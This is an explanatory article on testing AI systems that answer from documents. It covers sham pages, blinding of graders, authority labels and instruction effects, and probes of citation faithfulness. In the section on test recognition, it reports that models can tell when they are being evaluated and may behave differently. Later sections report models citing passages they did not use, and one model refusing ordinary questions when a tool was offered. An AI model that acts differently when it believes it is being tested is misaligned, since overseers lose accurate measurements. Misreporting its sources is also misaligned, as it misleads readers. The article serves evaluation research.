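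The main difference from a drug trial is that any careful reader has to be able to see what is missing from a sham document, whereas an ideal placebo gives the patient no sign that the active ingredient is missing. Only the experiment should be hidden. A tester can use the model's replies to distinguish recognition of the missing content from recognition of the experiment.

| Reply to the sham page | What the model noticed |
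| --- | --- |
| "The page gives no Sunday closing time." | The missing content, as it should |
| "Someone seems to have deleted the Sunday row." | The editing, so the sham needs repair |
| "This looks like a test of whether I check my sources." | The experiment |
| "6 p.m." | Unknown |

A reply like the second can have several causes. The new text may be oddly worded, or the sham may contradict itself, for example if the date in the page's footer is earlier than the events the page announces. The sham may also contradict something outside the page, such as a search preview that still shows the old text. An agent might mention any of these clues in its written reasoning before it answers.

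The third reply can also occur with a real page, because the question may sound like an exam question. If the model suspects a test equally often in both arms, the comparison between them may still be fair, but the result might not apply to ordinary use, because a model that suspects a test may read its documents more carefully. If the model suspects a test only when the page is a sham, the comparison is in doubt.

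### How well models recognise tests

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each record, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the interaction seemed to come from a benchmark. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

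The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test record scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the models tested from each of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the newest did best, so models released since may well do better still.

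Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that models answer such questions honestly, which nobody has tested. Models do sometimes raise the possibility without being asked. During a retrieval test in 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote that some of the text may have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention".

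A model may also detect a difference without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using only the models' internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7. This shows that the information was present in the models, but not that it affected their answers. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which strengthening or suppressing such signals changed how models behaved in safety tests.

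None of these figures measures how well a model can spot a sham document. Test records differ from real ones in subject, format and many other ways, whereas a matched sham differs from its original in one detail. A model with an AUROC of 0.89 on whole conversations might do no better than chance on well-matched shams, so testers have to check whether the model can spot the shams they use.

One finding in *EvalDetectBench* is directly useful for building shams. Every judge rated real coding conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as more like real use than those written by other models. Among these real conversations, the identity of the model that wrote them explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. Having another model rewrite up to the last nine messages didn't remove the difference.

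If a language model writes the shams and people wrote the originals, a detector may react to the writer instead of the missing content. One remedy is to have the same model lightly rewrite the real pages, keeping all their facts, so that both arms show the same signs of the model's writing. The real arm then no longer uses the original pages, but a few runs with the untouched originals would show whether the rewriting changed the answers.

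### A detection check

A tester can adapt this method to sham documents. The check should use separate conversations, because asking about shams during the main test would tell the model that they exist.

1. Mix equal numbers of real and sham pages in random order, and show each one in a new conversation to the same version of the model as in the main test.
2. Ask whether the page is an ordinary page or one that somebody has altered for an experiment, with "don't know" as an option, and ask for the reason.
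3. Do this once with the page alone and once with the page and the question about it.
4. Train an outside classifier to sort the pages by features such as length, punctuation and vocabulary. Test it on new pages, and keep both versions of a page on the same side of the split.
5. Calculate the Bang index for each arm and the AUROC for the whole set.

Showing the model the page without the question helps separate the two kinds of recognition. Without the question, a missing Sunday closing time is unlikely to stand out, so if the model can still pick out the shams, they probably contain marks of editing. Suppose the index for shams is 0.05 with the page alone and 0.60 with the question added, while the index for real pages stays near zero. Then the sham pages probably look normal, and the model recognized them by the missing answer. The reasons the model gives can support this explanation, although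 they may not be the real ones.

The wording of the detection question affects the result. In *EvalDetectBench*, using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08 compared with choosing the best set for each. A tester who tries only one wording might conclude too quickly that the shams are undetectable. It is better to try several wordings on some of the pages and report the results of the best one on the rest.

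Asking about alterations may also make the model rate every page as more likely to be altered. This doesn't affect the AUROC if it raises the scores of real and sham pages equally, which is why Li and colleagues preferred that measure. They acknowledge that the effect may not be equal. The score of an ambiguous page might rise more than that of a clearly normal one.

The outside classifier can find a difference that the model under test never reports, such as every sham being 5% shorter than its original. This doesn't prove that the model noticed the difference or that it changed any answers, but the tester can then fix it. If both the model and the classifier perform at chance on a large set of pages, the shams are probably well hidden.

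When the check finds a problem, repairing the shams is safer than adjusting the results. Adjusting for the rate of correct guesses would be especially risky here, because a model often identifies a sham by reading it properly. Giving those cases less weight would be like removing patients from a drug trial when their improvement led them to guess that they had received the drug.

### Blinding the graders

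Some answers need a grader to judge whether they are correct, complete or well supported. The grader, whether a person or a language model, shouldn't see which arm an answer came from, the file names or anything else that identifies the sham. The grader should receive answers from all arms in random order, each with the question and a previously checked reference answer.

The judge should also come from a different model family than the one being tested, because models tend to favour their own writing. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (Cochran, 2026) lists other known problems with model judges, such as favouring longer answers or answers in a certain position.

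Cochran's study illustrates these precautions, although it isn't a sham test. He tested whether reorganising a 709-page wiki would let an agent answer questions as well but more cheaply. He built four versions with identical pages but different ways of finding them, and registered the plan before the main runs. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 960 answers to 40 questions. GPT-5, which comes from another company, graded them in random order without being told which version each answer came from. Before grading, Cochran recorded a digital fingerprint of the reference answers so that any later change could be detected.

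The original and fully reorganised versions scored almost the same, 6.30 and 6.32 out of 8. But the grading failed the plan's required check against a human grader. Cochran graded 144 of the answers himself, also blind to the version, and his agreement with GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.23, below the plan's minimum of 0.60. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

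On correctness, the two graders gave identical scores 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.30, partly because kappa can be low when nearly all answers get the same mark. The graders did disagree often on citations and padding, where they gave identical scores to 56% and 49% of answers.

Under the plan, Cochran would in this case revise the grading rules and have all the answers graded again. He didn't, partly because the judge was blind to the version, so he thought new rules would mostly affect the general level of the citation and padding scores. This isn't very convincing, because a judge who can't favour a version by name can still favour a style that one version produces more often. Answers from the reorganised wiki did better on padding and citations, which made up for slightly lower scores on correctness and completeness. On those last two measures alone, the reorganised version was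 0.18 points worse out of 4 (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.33). The finding of equal quality therefore depended on the padding and citation scores, on which the two graders disagreed most.

An answer in a sham test can also reveal which input the model received. A grader who reads "The page gives no Sunday closing time" will guess that the page was a sham. Surgical trials have the same problem. Boutron and colleagues found that some researchers covered scars with a hat or a fake dressing, or asked patients not to mention their treatment. A tester can similarly remove citations and page titles before answers are graded for correctness. Checking whether a cited page supports the answer is a separate task, because that grader has to see the page.

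Some unblinding is unavoidable because removing the refusal itself would destroy the result. A program can first separate out the plain refusals, using the same rule for every arm, so that the judge sees only the remaining answers. A separate run of the judge can then guess which arm each answer came from, and the Bang index of those guesses measures how much the answers still reveal about the arm.

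For short factual answers, fixed string matching can replace the judge. A program searches the replies for the same accepted forms that the tester used to check the shams for leakage. The program needs no blinding because it applies the same rule to every arm, but it can still make more mistakes in one arm than another. For example, it would count "The page doesn't confirm that the pool closes at 6 p.m." as giving the answer, and replies like this are probably more common with shams. A person who doesn't know which arm each reply came from should therefore check a random sample of matches and non-matches from each arm.

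The analyst can stay blind too if the data file labels the arms A and B until the rules for excluding cases are final. Renaming two columns takes a minute, so this is worth doing even though there is hardly any evidence on how much it matters in medicine. Pitre and colleagues found only one study with usable data on blinding statisticians.

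## Separating the content of evidence from the expectation it creates

Blinding keeps expectations the same in every arm but doesn't measure their effect. To measure it, an experimenter has to vary what people are told as well as what they receive. Expectancy is the effect of believing, or being told, that one has received the real treatment. Its counterpart in a document test is the effect of a label such as "official source" or an instruction such as "trust the documents".

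### How large the placebo effect on pain is

The effect of expectation should be easy to see in pain trials, because patients report their own pain. *Placebo analgesia in physical and psychological interventions* (Hohenschurz-Schmidt, Phalip and colleagues) combined 17 trials that each had a treatment, a sham and an untreated arm. Shortly after treatment, pain scores were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the sham arms than in the untreated arms (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.33), or about 4 points on a 100-point scale if the standard deviation is 20. This difference made up 39% of the treatments' short-term benefit. The review found no placebo effect at later follow-ups, but only seven trials measured pain in the medium term and three in the long term.

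The 0.21 measures expectancy imperfectly. *Interaction between drug and placebo effects* points out that patients in a trial know they might get the sham, so they may expect less than ordinary patients do, which would make the figure too low. Disappointment among untreated patients, which was also possible in CSAW, would make it too high. The shams also differed in more than what patients believed. Those involving hands-on contact had larger effects than switched-off devices.

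### The balanced placebo design

The balanced placebo design varies the treatment and the information separately, which gives four conditions:

| | Told "no drug" | Told "drug" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Receives no drug** | A: neither | C: expectation alone |
| **Receives the drug** | B: drug alone | D: drug and expectation |

Researchers have mostly used the balanced placebo design to study alcohol and caffeine in healthy volunteers, according to *Considering the case for an antidepressant drug trial involving temporary deception*. Its main drawback is that half of the information given to participants is false, so experimenters have to deceive people and explain afterwards, which is hard to justify with patients.

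An ordinary blinded trial has no equivalent of conditions A and B, because everyone in it knows they may be getting the drug. It estimates the drug's effect by subtracting the placebo group's improvement from the drug group's. *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response* notes that this subtraction assumes the two effects are additive, meaning the drug adds the same amount of improvement whatever the patient expects.

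### Lidocaine, given openly and in secret

*Randomised Controlled Trials May Underestimate Drug Effects* (Lund, Vase and colleagues, 2014) tested this assumption on 48 healthy volunteers, of whom 46 finished. Each volunteer had four briefly painful injections of strong salt water into the jaw muscle. Two of the injections also contained lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For one injection with lidocaine and one without, the investigator mixed in a second liquid in front of the volunteer and called it a potent painkiller. For the other two, the investigator mentioned only the salt water. The order was random, and the investigator didn't know which injections contained lidocaine.

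Volunteers rated their pain continuously until it stopped. The researchers used the area under this curve, which combines how much it hurt with how long. Compared with condition A, the reductions were:

| Effect | Comparison | Reduction in pain (mm²) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lidocaine alone | A − B | 4,653 |
| Expectation alone | A − C | 1,626 |
| Sum of the two | | 6,279 |
| Both together | A − D | 5,455 |

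The combined effect was 824 smaller than the sum of the separate effects; the last two rows would be equal if the effects were additive. An ordinary trial subtracts the placebo effect from the combined effect, which here gives 5,455 − 1,626 = 3,829 for lidocaine. This is 18% less than its effect when volunteers didn't know they were getting it.

The evidence against additivity is fairly weak. The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), and for peak pain it wasn't (p = 0.065). Pain can't fall below zero, so when two treatments both work, there may be too little pain for their effects to add up fully. Lund and colleagues found a larger gap among volunteers with large placebo effects, but this could partly be an artefact, because the gap and the placebo effect are calculated from the same pain ratings. *Placebo effects in analgesia*, a later review, reports that combined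 effects have been both smaller and larger than the sum of the separate effects, and leaves the question open.

Testers can subtract a sham score from a real score to find the effect of the content under the label they used, without assuming additivity. They need that assumption to apply the result to another label. A test that presents every page as official doesn't show how much the same content would matter on a page marked as unverified.

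### Crossing content with labels

The same four-way design works with documents. Suppose the town's assistant answers the same 200 questions in four arms. In each arm, the pages are either real or sham, and the line above each page reads either "Official page, checked today" or "Unverified copy". Everything else stays the same. The invented results below are the share of correct answers in each arm.

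| | Real page | Sham page | Effect of content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **"Official page, checked today"** | 86% | 52% | 34 points |
| **"Unverified copy"** | 74% | 60% | 14 points |
| **Effect of the official label** | 12 points | −8 points | |

A main effect is the average effect of one factor across both levels of the other. The interaction is how much one factor changes the effect of the other.

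Main effect of content = (34 + 14) / 2 = 24 points

Main effect of label = (12 − 8) / 2 = 2 points

Interaction = 34 − 14 = 20 points

The label raises the score on real pages by 12 points and lowers it on shams by 8. Its main effect is small because these changes largely cancel out. The assistant may copy the closing time more readily from a page labeled official, and when such a page gives no time, it may say so instead of answering from memory.

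A tester who used only one label would have measured the effect of the content as 34 or 14 points, depending on the label. Each figure is correct for its own label, so the test should include the label the assistant receives in normal use. The interaction takes more data to estimate than either main effect. If the four scores are independent and equally noisy, its standard error is twice as large. Scores near 100% can also create an interaction, much as pain near zero can, because a label can't add 12 points to a score of 95%.

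This design measures how labels and instructions affect a model's answers. The label is part of the text the model receives, so the design doesn't presume that the model has beliefs or hopes like a patient's.

Another difference from medicine is that a label can be evidence. Knowing that a page is official is a good reason to believe what it says, whereas calling an injection a painkiller doesn't change what is in it. A label effect is therefore a fault only when the label is unfounded, or when the model follows it against much better evidence.

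### What a claim of authority does

Models can respond strongly to a label with no evidence behind it. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) asked eight models trivia questions with and without a short note that attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source". In every model except Gemini-3.1-Pro, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct without it.

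Five of the models received the same wrong answer with different attributions, to test whether the wording mattered. The hedged suggestion changed the fewest answers in every model, and the verified source changed the most. A factual note in the same format, used as a placebo, changed at most 2.9% of answers, so most of the effect came from the endorsement rather than the presence of an extra note.

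The way a source is presented also affects research agents. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested six combinations of agent software and language model on sources containing misleading information. On average, they adopted the false conclusion 61.0% of the time when the source had high authority and 46.2% when it had low authority. The gap between formats was wider, at 61.0% for papers and 37.5% for posts, but it is harder to interpret because papers usually differ from posts in style and level of detail as well as apparent authority.

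### RAG-Stress: the same passage under two instructions

*RAG-Stress* tests instructions instead of labels. For each question, the researchers made a counterfactual edit to one statement in a passage that contained the correct answer. They gave models the original or edited passage with one of two instructions. The strict instruction was to use the documents as the "primary source of truth", even if they seemed mistaken. The soft instruction let the model use the documents but told it to "prefer your own knowledge if the documents conflict with well-known facts".

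In one example, a Llama model answered "Tomb Raider" both closed-book and when given the original passage. When given a passage edited to support "Uncharted", it still answered "Tomb Raider" under the soft instruction but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict one.

The main experiment tested fifteen systems on three question collections: TriviaQA-RC, HotpotQA and SearchQA. Four were search agents, but their live search was turned off, so every system read the same fixed passages. The table gives the average results for TriviaQA-RC. Unlike the override rate, accuracy with original passages covers all the questions.

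| Systems | Override rate, strict | Override rate, soft | Accuracy with original passages, strict | Accuracy with original passages, soft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seven models used through an online service, such as GPT-5.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% | 90.2% | 90.3% |
| Four small open models | 37.0% | 24.5% | 79.0% | 78.5% |
| Four models trained as search agents | 48.0% | 37.6% | 83.2% | 83.3% |

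The strict instruction raised the override rate by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 points across all fifteen systems, depending on the collection. An increase is expected, since a model that adopts the foil under the strict instruction is doing what it was told. The size of the increase is more informative, because only the instruction changed and not the passages. The search agents adopted the foil on more than a third of known questions even when told to prefer their own knowledge.

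Several checks support the result:

- Two rewordings of the instructions, tried on two models, gave gaps of 7.8 to 11.6 points, close to those from the original wording.
- On medical exam questions in English and Chinese, all fifteen systems had higher override rates under the strict instruction.
- People reviewed 1,000 of the edits and found that 88.1% were sound on every criterion. Keeping only those edits raised the average gap from 12.3 to 12.8 points.

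The override rate also varied with the position of the altered statement in the passage. Under the strict instruction, the average rate on TriviaQA-RC was 37.0% when the statement came at the end, 31.4% at the beginning and 30.3% in the middle. A smaller check with confidence intervals confirmed only that the rate was highest at the end.

The table suggests that the instruction matters much more when the passage is wrong, but its two measures cover different questions, so one can't be subtracted from the other. A separate experiment with two small models used the same 500 questions in all four conditions, so the interaction can be calculated from its results. The figures are the change in correct answers when the strict instruction replaced the soft one.

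| Model | With original passages | With edited passages | Interaction (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | −2.4 points | −11.8 points | −9.4 (−11.9 to −6.9) |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.4 points | −5.7 points | −5.3 (−7.5 to −3.3) |

The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the main results, but both intervals are well away from zero. The models gave the foil at most 0.3% of the time with the original passages, so the edits caused them to adopt it.

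The strict instruction also brought no clear benefit. On questions the models had answered incorrectly closed-book, original passages led to the correct answer roughly 70% to 73% of the time under either instruction. This makes sense because the soft instruction only lets a model reject documents that contradict its existing knowledge. When the model has no relevant knowledge, the two instructions are nearly equivalent.

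The gap in override rates between instructions is more dependable than the rates themselves. Llama-3-8B's rate under the strict instruction was about 38% in the main experiment and 64.5% in the separate one, although both used TriviaQA questions. The separate experiment used a compressed version of the model, different passages and a different selection of questions. The gap between instructions hardly changed, at 12.3 percentage points in the main experiment and 14.0 in the separate one.

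### Offering a tool the question doesn't need

A tool can change an answer even if the model never calls it. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 pairs of questions in ten subjects, each with its own tool. One question in each pair needed the tool, such as one asking for the current weather in Paris. The other was on the same subject but didn't need the tool, such as one asking which layer of the atmosphere contains most of the weather. Six models answered the second kind of question with and without the tool available.

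Making tools available was enough to lower the share of correct answers from 98.2% to 63.5%. The researchers then added a short instruction that tools are optional and don't limit which questions the model may answer.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Called the tool | Correct, tool available and instruction added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | 64.4% |
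| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | 95.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 83.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite lost 76 points but called the tool in fewer than 8% of cases, so tool results can't explain most of the loss. Without the tool, it correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed, but with a weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. The model seems to have treated the tool as a limit on what it was allowed to answer. Llama 3.3 70B, by contrast, called the unnecessary tool in most cases, which probably caused many of its errors.

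The instruction recovered most of the lost answers, but it had mixed effects on questions that needed the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool for 72.4% of them, down from 94.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Llama's accuracy on the same questions rose from 35.0% to 87.2%.

An earlier tool call in the same conversation also changed many answers. Of the 1,056 correct answers lost when the tool became available, 410 were correct again after such a call, but another 232 correct answers were lost. Each question ran only once per condition, so some of these changes could be noise, but noise can't explain a fall of 76 points. Two of the six models showed almost no effect, and newer models may behave differently.

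Comparing an assistant that has a tool with one that doesn't measures the combined effect of the tool's results and of having the tool available. To isolate the effect of the results, the tester should keep the tool and its description in both arms and change only what the tool returns.

### What citations do to a reader's trust

People who read the answers have expectations in the ordinary sense, and a citation can raise them even if the source contributed nothing. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people, chosen to represent US adults. Participants rated how much they trusted answers taken from Google's AI Overviews, which were presented to some as AI-generated and to others as ordinary search results. On average, people trusted the same text less when it was presented as AI-generated.

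Adding reference links to the AI answers raised participants' trust. The researchers randomly varied whether the links were valid or invalid (for example, invented or broken), and this made no difference to trust.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate each answer from 1 to 10. Participants were randomly assigned to see no citations, one or five. The average rating was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so one citation raised trust and four more added almost nothing.

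Some participants received random citations, taken from other people's questions. In a regression, having a citation raised trust by 0.39 points, but this increase was 0.27 points smaller when the citation was random. Random citations therefore left trust about 0.13 points higher than no citations. This difference is too small to be sure of, especially because the analysis appears to treat ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people. Citation quality mattered in this experiment, unlike in Li and Aral's, perhaps because the random web addresses were visibly unrelated to the question.

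Even the valid citations played no part in the answers, because the chatbot wrote each answer before the software searched the web for pages to cite. People still trusted the answers more when they had these citations.

Ding and colleagues also report lower trust when participants checked the citations, which meant moving the mouse over a number to see the web address. Participants did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. They chose what to check, so this finding doesn't establish that checking lowered trust. Those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check, as the researchers' own theory predicts. Testing whether checking changes trust would require randomly assigning some readers to check.

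### Explanations written for a different case

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) also used a sham to test explanations, but its judges were language models, so it is a separate kind of evidence and can't confirm results from studies with human readers. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated how far a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was from the true figure, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They saw the forecast and its supporting data with no explanation, with the explanation written for that forecast, or with a sham explanation written for a different forecast.

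| Explanation | Correct estimates | Average confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for a different forecast | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither explanation measurably improved accuracy. The real one raised confidence (p = 0.002), and the placebo may have done so too (p = 0.051). Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, drives the increase. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because the placebo's effect is borderline and finding no significant difference between the two explanations doesn't show that their effects are equal.

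A real explanation did more harm in another of their experiments. The researchers distorted the data behind some forecasts and asked the judges which forecasts were unreliable. The judges caught 30% of the distorted forecasts when they saw no explanation and 15% when they saw one. The explanations accurately described how the forecasting program had used the distorted data, which may have made the forecasts seem sensible. The researchers suspect that people would be even easier to reassure, but they didn't test any.

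## Testing whether a cited document is the one the answer used

Replacing every document with a sham shows whether an answer depended on the evidence as a whole, but a citation refers to one document. Suppose the assistant reads five pages, answers that the pool closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and cites the pool's own page. It may have taken the time from the council's leisure guide, another of the five. Replacing all five pages at once can't show which one it used.

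To check the citation, a tester can leave the evidence in place and try to get the system to cite a different page, or remove the cited page and see whether the answer changes.

### The planting probe

The lure comes from the 2024 preprint of the paper that separated citation correctness from faithfulness, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024). It has four steps:

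1. The model answers a question from several retrieved documents and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words from a cited part of the answer and appends them to a document that the model did not cite for those words.
3. The model answers the same question again with the doctored document among its sources.
4. The tester checks whether the model now cites the doctored document for the same statement.

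A model that cites the document it drew on shouldn't cite another one just because it contains a few matching words. If a model does this, it may be choosing citations by word overlap.

Wallat and colleagues ran the probe on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They took the questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real user questions answerable from Wikipedia. The planted phrases, such as "Emperor penguin", were usually two to four tokens long.

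| Where the phrase went | Reruns in which the model cited that document for the phrase |
| --- | --- |
| A random document | 12% |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A document the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper states that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalized, but that figure measures how often a lure worked under the most favourable conditions rather than the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The rates also appear to exclude the 30% to 37% of reruns in which the original statement didn't reappear in the new answer. If those counted as failures of the lure, the 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%.

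### Adding a no-planting control

The original probe had no control arm, so it couldn't show how often the model would have cited the same documents without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added one in September 2026, in a reproduction with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The model received five passages and had to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They planted the four consecutive words from each sentence that had the most letters in total.

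In one example, the researchers asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage from the article about him. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article about Ledger was still available.

The control uses the same passages without the planted words. The effect of planting is the difference:

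Attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

The control rate depends heavily on which passage the researchers doctored.

For a retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite, it is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original input, and because the model always chose the most probable next token, it would give the original answer again, which didn't cite the passage for the sentence in question.

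Another variant replaced an uncited passage with one retrieved for a different question, then planted the words there. Because a model might cite the out-of-place passage even without the planted words, new control runs replaced the passage but planted nothing. Across all the models tested, the replacement passage was cited in 17 of 7,625 control runs, or 0.2%.

In the last variant, the researchers used only passages that the answer already cited for another sentence. The control rate is therefore 100% if the outcome is whether the model cites the passage anywhere in its answer.

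| Question collection | Cited anywhere, words planted | Cited anywhere, nothing planted | Attributable rate | Attributable rate for the matching sentence only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 58 of 69 (84.1%) | 69 of 69 | −15.9 points | +13.0 points |
| QAMPARI | 97 of 123 (78.9%) | 123 of 123 | −21.1 points | +13.0 points |
| HAGRID | 50 of 61 (82.0%) | 61 of 61 | −18.0 points | +19.7 points |
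| RAGTruth | 558 of 623 (89.6%) | 623 of 623 | −10.4 points | +10.6 points |

Rates of 79% to 90% would look like widespread post-rationalization without the control. Once the control is included, planting seems to make the model less likely to cite the passage, but that isn't informative either, because a rate that starts at 100% can only go down and any edit that changes the answer will lower it. The last column is more useful because it counts only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words. Its effect is positive in all four collections, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

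The 55% figure for Command R+ doesn't necessarily have this fault, because Wallat and colleagues were looking for citations attached to the planted statement. But the control casts doubt on excluding reruns in which the statement didn't reappear. Even with nothing planted, the four words came back in 60% to 74% of answers because the model tended to write the same sentence again. Khan and Bhuyan therefore scored every rerun.

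### Search agents trained to answer correctly

Khan and Bhuyan tested whether training a model to search also teaches it to cite more faithfully. They compared the base model with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three agents trained from it by reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model when an automatic check finds its final answer correct. The table shows the main measure, the attributable rate for retrieved but uncited passages.

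| Question collection | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was detectably better than the base model. R-Search was 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). This isn't surprising, since none of the rewards depended on which passage the agent cited.

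However, the study could have missed improvements large enough to be useful. It had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, which is half the base model's rate on Natural Questions. For Search-R1 on that collection, the interval runs from 6.9 points better to 4.2 points worse, so the training could have nearly halved the rate. The agents also couldn't search during the test. All the models received the same five passages, which makes the comparison fair but doesn't show how the agents cite pages they find themselves.

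Rates differ more between collections than between models. RAGTruth uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and its answers are longer, but it isn't clear whether either explains its low rates. For 37% of the questions in Natural Questions, all five passages came from a single article, so a misplaced citation might still lead a reader to the right article.

### Is citing the planted passage a mistake?

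Planting puts words from the answer into the doctored passage. The model was told to use only the numbered passages, so it might cite that one because it is following instructions rather than post-rationalizing. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this possibility and say that checking a sample of cases by hand would show how often it applies, but they haven't done this.

Whether citing the altered page is correct depends on the words added. If a tester appends "the pool closes at 6 p.m. on Sunday" to a page about the library, the page now states the answer, so citing it is correct. If the tester appends only "closes at 6 p.m.", the sentence seems to be about the library, and citing it for the pool's closing time is a mistake. "Heath Ledger plays the" falls in between, because it names the actor but breaks off before the role, and the cartoon summary has just mentioned the Joker.

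A tester can reduce the ambiguity by having a judge read each doctored passage first and discarding any that now support the claim. In another arm, the tester could plant the same words in scrambled order. If the citation still moves, it is much less plausible that the model is obeying the words. The tester should also vary their position, because Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end, where altered statements had the most influence in *RAG-Stress*.

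Evidence from inside a model gives the word-matching explanation some support. Van Dort and Heuss copied parts of Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity between runs with relevant and irrelevant documents to see which parts made it add a citation. An important signal was that the document and the question named the same thing, such as Uganda. The model's internal state at the answer mattered less than they had expected. They suggest that the model may choose citations through a separate process while it writes the answer.

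This doesn't fully explain the Ledger case, because his name was in the answer and not in the question. The analysis also covered only one small model and a narrow set of simple questions.

Even a clear result from the planting probe shows only which passage the model cites, which may not be where it got the answer. A model might take the answer from the article about Ledger and then cite the wrong passage. A citation that stays on the original passage doesn't prove that the model used the document either, since that passage may match the answer's words better than the doctored one does.

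### Citations on answers from memory

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) separately tested whether the answer came from the passages or from the model's memory. They chose a date or number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, and changed it in every passage. If the model still gave the original value, they counted the claim as coming from memory. By this measure, 1.2% of claims from the smallest of six models came from memory, compared with 15.7% from Llama-3.1-8B.

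The four larger models cited a passage for 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for claims that followed the passages. The citations for claims from memory were wrong, because the edit had removed the value from every passage.

The rates depend on how the researchers made the edits. At first they changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage could give the year as 2029 while its title, "2016 Summer Olympics", still revealed the true one. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%. As in *ClashEval*, the rate also depended on how far the edit was from the truth. It was 4.6% when they moved dates by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. Abbas and colleagues therefore suggest that the test is better described as measuring resistance to contradicting evidence.

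Since the edit changes every passage in the same way, it also can't show which of them the model used.

### Removing one document at a time

The obvious way to test a single document is a leave-one-out test, in which the tester removes that document, keeps the others and runs the question again. Let *v* be the share of runs that give the original answer. The leave-one-out score of document *i* is

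*v*(all documents) − *v*(all documents except *i*)

This test fails when two documents contain the same fact, as with the *Animorphs* question in *CUE-R*. Suppose both the pool's page and the council's leisure guide give the Sunday closing time. The tester asks the question 100 times in each of four arms, replacing each omitted page with a matched sham.

| Pages that give the closing time | Runs that answer "6 p.m." |
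| --- | --- |
| Both | 96 |
| Pool page only | 95 |
| Council guide only | 94 |
| Neither | 10 |

Replacing the pool page and the council guide together lowers the count by 86 points, so the answer depends on the closing time they share. Neither page seems to matter when scored separately, because the pool page's score is 96 − 94 = 2 points and the council guide's is 96 − 95 = 1 point.

*An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI* (2024) describes the same problem with training data. If two copyright owners hold nearly identical material, removing either owner's material makes little difference, and a payment scheme based on leave-one-out scores might pay neither of them. The paper turns to the Shapley value, which averages a source's contribution over all the combinations of other sources it could join. With two pages, the pool page's share is

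½ × (95 − 10) + ½ × (96 − 94) = 43.5 points

The council guide gets ½ × (94 − 10) + ½ × (96 − 95) = 42.5 points, and the two shares add up to 86.

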